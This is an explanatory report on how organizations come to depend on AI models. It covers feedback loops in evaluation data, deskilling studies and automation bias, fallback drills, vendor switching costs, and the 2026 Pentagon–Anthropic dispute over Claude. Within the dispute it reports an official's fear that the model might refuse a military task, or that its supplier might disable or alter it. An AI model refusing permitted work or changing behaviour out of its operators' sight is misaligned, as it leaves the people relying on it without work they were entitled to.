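When a model shapes the data used to judge it, hidden errors make it look more valuable than it is, so the organization overestimates what it would lose by removing it. The loop also increases the organization's actual dependence by leaving it short of clean data. A replacement needs examples that the old model did not influence, and collecting them adds to the cost of switching.

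Vaid and colleagues also simulated this problem. They assumed that a hospital first used a model to predict kidney injury, which can lead to death, and later built a second model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings prevented the injury, 185 of those 404 patients survived instead, and the share of survivors whom the second model correctly did not flag fell from 63% to 54%. Removing the affected patients from the data, or marking them, helped when few warnings had succeeded but made no noticeable difference when more had. Both remedies also require a record of which predictions doctors acted on. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that the researchers urged health systems to start keeping one promptly.

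*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that family doctors could already see the third version of a Scottish score for predicting emergency hospital admissions while the fourth was being developed. Any admission those doctors had prevented would be missing from the new version's data.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that once a model is in use, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. This is true of any single patient or claim, but an organization can still learn how similar cases turn out without the model if it keeps some of them beyond the model's influence.

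### Ways to test for a loop

An organization can make *randomized exceptions*, overriding the model in a few cases chosen by chance. The insurer could investigate a random 1% of the claims that its fraud model cleared, and a police force could send some patrols to randomly chosen districts. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a stricter version, in which people are given entirely random predictions before the model goes live. If outcomes then differ between people given different predictions, the predictions themselves must have had an effect. Comparing outcomes after a real model's predictions wouldn't show this, because the model gives different predictions to different kinds of people.

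The alternative is to withhold some cases from the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose caring for a random group of patients without a risk score, then training the next version of the model only on their data. The hospital has to choose this group in advance rather than use patients who got a score and no treatment, since the score may be why they went untreated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model benefits patients by giving randomly chosen doctors access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* finds only a handful of trials of this kind. Many studies instead compare results before and after installation, so they can't separate the model's effect from anything else that changed at the time.

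A third approach compares the model with *outcomes it cannot influence*, as Lum and Isaac did with the health survey. The insurer could use repair invoices, because a roofer's bill belongs to a home claim whichever department paid it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system that checks AI readings of medical images against diagnoses that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. The extraction can introduce errors, and the comparison is independent only if the radiologists wrote their reports without seeing the AI's reading. When a second model screens the first one's output, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that people review a random sample of what it rejected as well as what it accepted, because otherwise they would never see good output that was wrongly rejected.

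An organization that can't randomize may still be able to compare cases on either side of a threshold, the approach behind *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025). The insurer holds claims that score above 0.7, and a claim at 0.71 is much like one at 0.69. If customers with claims just above the threshold are much more likely to leave at renewal than those with claims just below it, the hold is probably the cause. This comparison provides little evidence about claims with scores far from 0.7.

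### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the insurer suspects that its model makes twice as many errors as the clerks, 4% instead of 2%, although the files suggest that they are equal. It could send claims at random to the model or to the clerks, then have an experienced employee decide where each one belonged without knowing where it went. The usual formula for the number of claims in each group is

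**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For 2% and 4%, the insurer needs about 1,140 claims in each group, or roughly one week's claims in total. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives only 559 per group, but at that size an average result barely reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss the doubling about half the time.

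If the insurer only wants to know whether the model's true error rate is the recorded 2% or the suspected 4%, it can leave the clerks out. Checking about 480 of the model's claims in the same blind way would be enough.

Testing takes much longer when an organization is smaller or errors are rarer. A hospital that held out 100 patients a month would need almost a year to reach 1,140. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.2% to 0.4% takes about 11,700 cases in each group. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried their method on data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed its recommendations on the page at random. In the men's section, position affected clicks so slightly that the method detected the effect only about half the time with a sample of 100,000.

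### The ethics of withholding

When the insurer withholds the model's output and sends claims to clerks instead, the claimants are better off because the clerks misroute fewer claims, and the insurer pays the extra wages. In a hospital, however, a patient who doesn't get a useful warning may be injured.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues discuss a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. A new score trained on women whom doctors had already treated would underestimate the danger. If the score were withheld for one group, those women would face a somewhat higher risk of pre-eclampsia, because doctors would choose less accurately who needed aspirin. The researchers argue that withholding can still be more ethical, since it confines the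 harm from poor predictions to one group, while the alternatives eventually give everyone a worse score. Under their assumptions, the total harm grows no faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. Eight times as many patients would mean about four times the harm, so the harm per patient falls as the population grows.

A lower total doesn't settle whether a hospital may put some women at risk for the benefit of later patients, especially without asking them. The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the model helps, because patients then give up no proven benefit when its output is withheld. Nobody usually knows this when a model is first installed, so that is the best time to start testing. By the time health systems tested Epic's two sepsis models, staff already relied on the alerts, and it was too late to run the models silently.

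Some effects will be too small to detect with the number of cases an organization could ethically withhold. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that in such settings it may be wrong to use a model at all, unless the effect can be detected by a method that doesn't interfere with people's treatment. They add that these methods tend to need even more data.

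## Checking whether people can still do the work

When the insurer plans to send claims back to its clerks, for a test or in an emergency, it assumes they can still work as quickly and accurately as they did before it adopted the model. At that time, each of the twelve clerks sorted about 40 claims a day and misrouted 2% of them. Nobody has checked since then whether those figures still hold.

### How a human fallback disappears

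The most obvious way for an organization to lose skills is for staff to leave. The loss is immediate, but payroll records show how many people left, not what they knew. Stan (2026) reports in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* that experienced engineers left the carmaker before they could pass their knowledge on to its automated quality systems. Ford noticed the loss when those systems failed to catch design flaws.

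People who stay can lose practice. This probably happens over months, and it doesn't show in finished work while the model is running. Software engineers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that, when using AI, they less often broke a large problem into parts or stepped through code line by line to find a fault. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of professional developers, links incomplete checking of AI-written code to a weaker understanding of that code, and finds that seniority doesn't reliably make someone good at working with AI.

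Newcomers may never learn the work. The problem begins with their first task but may not show until the last people who trained without AI have left, years later. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on the accounts of 13 junior developers. Twelve reported that they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something or which library to use, because AI answered those questions. Without those questions, their seniors have lost an easy way to notice what a junior doesn't know. Most of the juniors also thought they were learning less deeply than they would have by reading and trial and error.

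### The colonoscopy studies

The main evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centers that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centers switched the AI on for some days and off for others, and the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients'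 age and sex.

The fall in detection rates may not be a loss of skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, or the doctors may have hurried, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centers where they had started highest, which would happen if those early rates were high by chance. The fall was largest among the five female doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance.

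Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost attention more than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such help become less motivated and focused without it. On average, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind that matters most, per examination as before.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

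| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped completely. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. But their result is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

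Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and also found no decline in unaided detection. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this result reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors normally improve over three years, which could hide a loss. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is therefore weak so far. The Polish result is still relevant to an organization worried about a sudden outage, because its staff, like those doctors, would be working without help they had used the day before.

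### What programmers learn with AI help

The evidence on newcomers is stronger because it includes randomized trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several functions at once. Each programmer was given two short tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

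The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. AI didn't make the programmers significantly faster on average, although everyone with it finished the second task in time and four of the 26 without it didn't. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

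Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
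| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these groups are tiny and that the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place. The overview also describes other trials with a similar pattern. In one with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked it to explain concepts. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, help from AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

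A newcomer can learn with AI, but a manager can't tell from the finished work whether they did. The programmers who scored 86% and those who scored 39% all started by having the assistant write their code.

### Why a reviewer may be no fallback

Many organizations have a person approve a model's output and assume that the person could take over if the model stopped. Reviewers are prone to *automation bias*, which *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines as a tendency to trust a system's output too much and accept it without adequate scrutiny. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* adds that people may defer to AI even when their own judgment is more accurate. It also describes the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen a system fail become reluctant to act on its output.

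In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 scans. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors with such training six written cases with advice from a language model. Some of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on average. Those who received advice without errors averaged 85%. The error rates in these experiments were far higher than the insurer's 4%. Reviewers may well catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because they have less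 reason to expect one.

An organization can set an upper limit on what a reviewer catches without running an experiment:

**share of errors caught ≤ share of outputs rejected ÷ model's error rate**

Suppose one employee reviews all 10,000 of the insurer's claims each month and approves 99% of them. Even if all 100 rejections are justified, the reviewer has caught only a quarter of the 400 errors. The reviewer also has about one minute per claim, while the clerks had about twelve. Someone who approved every claim without reading it would still be right 96% of the time, so being right about most claims doesn't show that a reviewer is skilled.

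To measure how many errors the reviewer catches, the insurer can add 100 claims deliberately assigned to the wrong department to the queue, count how many the reviewer rejects, and correct any the reviewer misses before they affect a claimant. But even a reviewer who caught all 100 would be a poor fallback, because one person working at the clerks' old speed could sort only about 8% of incoming claims. The first late claim would come after 3.3 working days instead of 3.

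### Employers that reversed job cuts

Some employers have discovered how much they needed their staff only after deciding to cut them. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. But according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to a workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologized, while still offering a payment to anyone who preferred to leave. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank admitted that it "should have been more thorough". The bank hasn't said what the episode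 cost, but the amount was probably small because the reversal came within about a month.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring for more than a year and said that its chatbot did the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality", and the company began recruiting customer service staff again. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna had two new freelance agents at that point and still described itself as "very much still AI-first". Klarna had always had a human fallback, because it was outsourcing work to "the few thousand human agents" mentioned in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. It has published no figure for the damage to quality.

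Ford's reversal was larger. Over three years it rehired, newly hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers, who now train junior staff and have rebuilt the AI tools. Cabili (2026), in *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails*, quotes chief executive Jim Farley, who said lower warranty and recall costs had saved "literally hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". That figure reflects better quality overall, so it doesn't measure how much relying on AI had cost Ford. Some coverage also goes beyond what Ford has said. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, says Ford fired many engineers in favor of AI, but Stan notes that Ford's vice president said only that experienced workers had left, and was vague about why.

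Such stories are a poor guide to how often cuts go wrong. A company whose cuts worked has no reversal to report. One that rehires may never announce it, a manager at the testing company SHL told Bussewitz (2026), a reporter for the Associated Press. In one survey, almost one in three US and Canadian hiring managers who had cut a role mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or similar work, according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026), but the survey comes from Robert Half, a recruiter that gains when employers rehire.

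SHL, which sells tests for assessing job applicants, surveyed 2,036 American and British workers. According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), 19.1% of the Americans said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them back. That figure is hard to believe because only 2.0% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment over six months, although the two surveys cover different periods. The workers' answers about their terms for returning may be more useful. Of those asked back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 8% would not return, so an employer can't count on getting its former staff back at their old wages.

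### A timed drill without the component

An employer can have its staff work without the model for a few days to find out what they can still do before it has to rely on those skills. The Decoder reports that experts who commented on the Polish study recommended regular practice without AI. No study has established the best way to run such a drill, so the following design is a suggestion.

The insurer starts by calling in the people who would have to take over, with no more notice than an outage would give them. Suppose six of the twelve clerks still work there in other jobs. They sort a random sample of recent claims without seeing the model's answers. An experienced employee, who hasn't seen the model's answers either, decides where each claim belonged. The model keeps running during the test, so no claimant has to wait. The insurer must also make sure the clerks don't use another AI system.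 In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about 25% still did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

The insurer records how many clerks come, how fast they work and how many claims they misroute. It also notes anything they lack, such as a login that has expired or instructions for a type of policy introduced since they left the job. The results might look like this:

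| | Before the model | In the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks available | 12 | 6 |
| Claims sorted per clerk per day | 40 | 30 |
| Share of incoming claims they can sort | 100% | 37.5% |
| Working days until the first late claim | no limit | 4.8 |
| Share of claims misrouted | 2% | 5% |
| Cost per claim, including errors | $6.80 | $10.00 |

From the staff list alone, the insurer would have expected the six clerks to handle half the claims and to stay within the deadline for six days. The drill also raises the estimate of how much the model saves compared with its fallback, from $4.70 to $7.90 per claim, although the model hasn't improved. Over a year of 120,000 claims, this adds $384,000 to the insurer's estimated dependence if the clerks don't improve with practice.

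The clerks may well improve with practice, so the insurer should compare their results from the first morning with those from the last afternoon. If speed and accuracy recover within days, the clerks were only rusty, and a short refresher would restore much of the fallback's value. The insurer should score clerks hired after the model arrived separately, because good scores from longer-serving colleagues could hide that the newer clerks never learned the work.

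The insurer needs about 480 claims to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4%, which would take these six clerks just under three days and cost $3,840 in wages. Where results vary more, a drill needs far more cases. A hospital would need about 1,250 colonoscopies in each period to detect a fall in the detection rate from 30% to 25%, by the formula for comparing two groups. It could therefore test its doctors only as a group. A software team could instead give its programmers code with a known fault and time them repairing it unaided, since Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap in fault-finding.

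A drill every three months is a reasonable start, because the Polish decline, if it was real, appeared within that time. If two or three drills in a row show no change, the insurer could hold them once or twice a year. It should repeat the drill sooner whenever one of the six clerks leaves or the rules for sorting claims change.

### Skills that are no longer worth keeping

Organizations have always let some skills lapse. Few accounting departments could still keep their books by hand, and few people think they should practice. Practicing old skills also takes time away from learning new ones. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had newly let them do, and 36.9% described work they couldn't do before. An employer that made them practice writing all their code by hand might lose more in new work than it gained in preserved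 skills.

This objection holds for many skills, and the insurer can check whether it applies to sorting claims. Four drills a year cost about $15,000. If practice would save the insurer $150,000 in a sudden withdrawal, the drills pay for themselves only when the yearly chance of such a withdrawal is above 10%. At 2%, the insurer would do better financially to skip the drills and let the skill fade, though the harm to claimants from late payouts could still justify the expense.

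The skills needed to judge the model's work are harder to give up. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact syntax of a function to matter less as AI tools spread, but they consider it essential for supervising AI that people can find faults, read code and understand concepts. The insurer likewise needs at least a few people who can sort claims without seeing the model's answers, or it can't measure the error rate. It doesn't need twelve of them if another supplier's model could take over the sorting within three days.

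## Replacing a supplier's model

Several companies sell models that could sort the insurer's claims. Changing the address to which its software sends each claim would take less than an hour, but the insurer has also adapted its work to its current model and would have to redo much of that adaptation for a new one.

The *switching cost* is the one-time cost of moving from one supplier's model to another's. *Vendor lock-in* means staying with a supplier because that cost exceeds the gain from leaving.

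### What has to be redone

Suppose a rival supplier offers a model that makes as many errors as the insurer's current one but costs $0.30 a claim instead of $0.50. The insurer lists what it would have to redo to switch.

| Work | Why the existing version won't do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, and the software that converts the output | They suit the habits of one model | $6,000 |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on the insurer's own claims) | The insurer keeps the examples, but the trained model stays with the old supplier | $8,000 |
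| Agents and automated workflows | Staff built them with the old supplier's tools | $4,000 |
| Tests | The results describe the old model | $4,000 |
| Six systems that use the output | Their thresholds fit the old model's scores | $30,000 |
| Security approval | Nobody has checked how the new supplier protects medical details | $10,000 |
| New contract, and a month of paying both suppliers | The old terms don't bind the new supplier | $7,000 |
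| Users' habits | Staff know when to doubt the old model | $3,000 |
| **Total** | | **$72,000** |

The move would save $24,000 a year, so it would take three years to pay for itself. Few models stay competitive that long, so the insurer would be sensible to keep its current one. The largest part of the switching cost comes from the six systems that use the model's output. With twenty such systems the total would be $142,000, so an insurer that hasn't identified which systems use the output can't know how much switching would cost.

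The cost of some items is hard to estimate before trying them. The prompt studies described earlier found that a prompt written for one model may work well on another or make it perform worse. Security approval costs little here but may take weeks, which matters a great deal if the old model is already unavailable.

### The theory of switching costs

The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer set out the standard theory in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). Suppliers charge customers little to win them and more once leaving would be costly for them, a pattern Farrell and Klemperer call "bargains-then-ripoffs".

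The insurer's figures show how it works. Suppose every supplier's own cost is $0.30 a claim, the insurer needs a model for two years, and a rival will offer to take over in the second year at cost. The insurer sorts 120,000 claims a year, so the most its current supplier can charge in the second year is

**rival's price + switching cost ÷ claims = $0.30 + $72,000 ÷ 120,000 = $0.90 per claim**

Each supplier can foresee this extra $0.60 and will give up as much as $0.60 in the first year to win the customer. Competition therefore pushes the first year's price down to −$0.30, so suppliers would pay the insurer to sign up. Over the two years the insurer pays an average of $0.30 a claim, which equals the suppliers' cost, so in this simple case lock-in changes only the timing of the insurer's payments.

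Suppliers rarely pay customers to join, because people would sign up just for the money. If the first-year price can't go below zero, the insurer pays $0.45 on average, and lock-in has made the model more expensive. A buyer who doesn't anticipate the second-year price is even worse off, because it may choose the supplier with the best first-year offer and the highest switching cost.

The prediction also changes if a supplier has to charge old and new customers the same price. A higher price earns more from customers who can't easily leave, but drives new ones to rivals. While a market is growing fast, new customers are worth more, so prices may stay low for everyone. Switching costs can even lower prices. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2009) simulated competition using records of orange juice and margarine purchases, and found lower prices with realistic switching costs than with none.

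### AI prices and supplier changes since 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US government agencies a year's use of their products for $1. Google then offered its own for 47 cents and xAI for 42 cents. The theory predicts prices this close to zero when customers will find it hard to switch suppliers later. But a company might also charge this little for publicity, and only the price at renewal can distinguish between the two explanations.

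Evidence of later price rises is weaker. Developers pay public prices for direct access to models, and these are mostly the same for old and new customers. They have moved in both directions. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost half as much per unit of input as GPT-4o had. GPT-5.2, released that December, cost 40% more than GPT-5. Anthropic cut the price of its top model by two-thirds in November 2025. This looks more like a growing market where suppliers still compete for new customers than one where they take advantage of existing ones.

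Customers seem reluctant to change suppliers. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 11% of the organizations building on language models had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on such models had fallen from 50% to 25% in about a year and a half. The low switching rate and the drop in share can both be right if organizations leave existing work where it is and give new projects to another supplier, as buyers with high switching costs would. But satisfied customers would also stay, so the 11% doesn't measure lock-in.

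The theory is mainly about prices, but a customer who can't easily leave is also exposed to disagreements about the contract's other terms. The best-documented removal of a widely used model began with such a disagreement.

### How the Defense Department came to rely on Claude

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Late that year Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the department's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the vetting for the company's top-secret clearance took 18 months. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

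Claude remained the only model authorized for classified use until early 2026. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" and that its competitors had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work alongside customers. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael's podcast account of how the department's leaders noticed their dependence. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic then asked Palantir, the contractor whose software gave the military access to Claude, whether the model had been used in the operation. Anthropic called this a routine inquiry. Michael took it as a sign that the model might refuse a task in the next operation and that the department would have nothing to replace it.

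The department had therefore adopted the model, approved it and used it in military operations before its leaders asked what would happen without it. They would have found out sooner from a list of the systems that used Claude.

### The dispute over use limits

Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two.

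Anthropic's reasons were partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted to.

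The department held that the military decides how to use its tools within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. In a March 2 memorandum, he also warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behavior during a war.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies that relied on them six months to do so. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk". *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) describes this label as normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth signed the formal decision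 on March 3, and days later the department's chief information officer told all its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the department's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash. A customer who changes supplier to escape a restriction may face a similar one from the new supplier.

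### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26 and again in a final judgment on August 27. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts the March decision with what followed in Washington. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The law at issue in California concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. Lin saw no sign that anyone really feared this, since Michael had written to Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal decision, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The judgment also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the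 Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer model Mythos in April.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a broader law. In April it declined to suspend the designation during the case. In that order, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court weighed a company's financial losses against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive sabotage, not a contractor openly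 enforcing limits on use.

Seventeen former national security officials have since urged the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling threatens every defense contractor. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to do so.

Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department has installed it. Lin took this as settling the concern about a hidden off-switch. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Both can be right, because an installed copy protects a customer from losing the model overnight, but a customer who needs the next version still depends on the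 supplier.

### What removal involved

What people had built with Claude was the hardest part to replace. Maven Smart Systems, Palantir's software for analyzing intelligence and selecting targets, contained prompts and workflows that engineers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* quotes a source as saying that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software as well as change the model. Some of those parts were the glue code described earlier.

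Staff and contractors told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that because of the change, developers faced losing agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some staff were querying datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had previously done. Others were "slow-rolling" the removal because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to commit to a new supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

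An organization that delays a switch and keeps building on the old model during the phase-out adds to the work it will have to redo. Still, the delay was reasonable for each of these people as long as a settlement looked likely. Someone who orders a removal can reduce delay by saying early whether the decision could be reversed.

Civilian agencies stopped much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", at about the time it was disabling the model. These agencies may have relied on Claude less, or they may have accepted the loss. The split rulings in April left them free to use Claude again during the litigation, according to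 MeriTalk.

### Unfamiliar errors

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, said in March that she expected the risk of automation bias to rise slightly at first after a switch to a new model. People who use a model for months learn which of its answers need a second look. After a switch, they keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones.

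Switching to the rival's model could hurt the insurer even if both models had the same error rate. Suppose staff notice 60% of the current model's 400 monthly errors because they know it confuses certain types of claim, so they miss 160. If they notice only 30% of the new model's errors, they miss 280, an increase of 75%. Comparing the models' error rates would not reveal this increase.

The insurer can shorten this period by running both models on the same claims for a few weeks and showing staff examples of claims on which the outputs differ. No public evidence shows whether military users missed more errors after the switch, and the people best placed to know work with classified material.

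### How the predictions turned out

On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, about seven months after the formal decision and more than a month after the deadline. According to the headline of Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), nobody had explained the delay. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

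In March, the staff and contractors mentioned earlier predicted how the removal would go, as did Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported his estimate. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) described the phase-out three months after it began.

| Expectation in March | What happened |
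|---|---|
| Swapping one model for another is simple (a source close to Palantir) | The whole department took about seven months |
| It would take more than a month to start moving (Stanley) | The department was still testing replacements for classified systems on June 8 |
| Certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security) | The whole move took about seven months |
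| Six months would be enough (Hegseth) | The department overran by about five weeks |
| Claude is the best model, and Grok is inconsistent (an IT contractor) | Michael said users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster |

Saunders's estimate was plausible, since Anthropic's own clearance had taken 18 months. But the department sets its own approval rules and had strong reason to hurry. It has not said whether the replacements went through the full process or a quicker one. A company that needs an outside regulator's approval couldn't count on the same speed.

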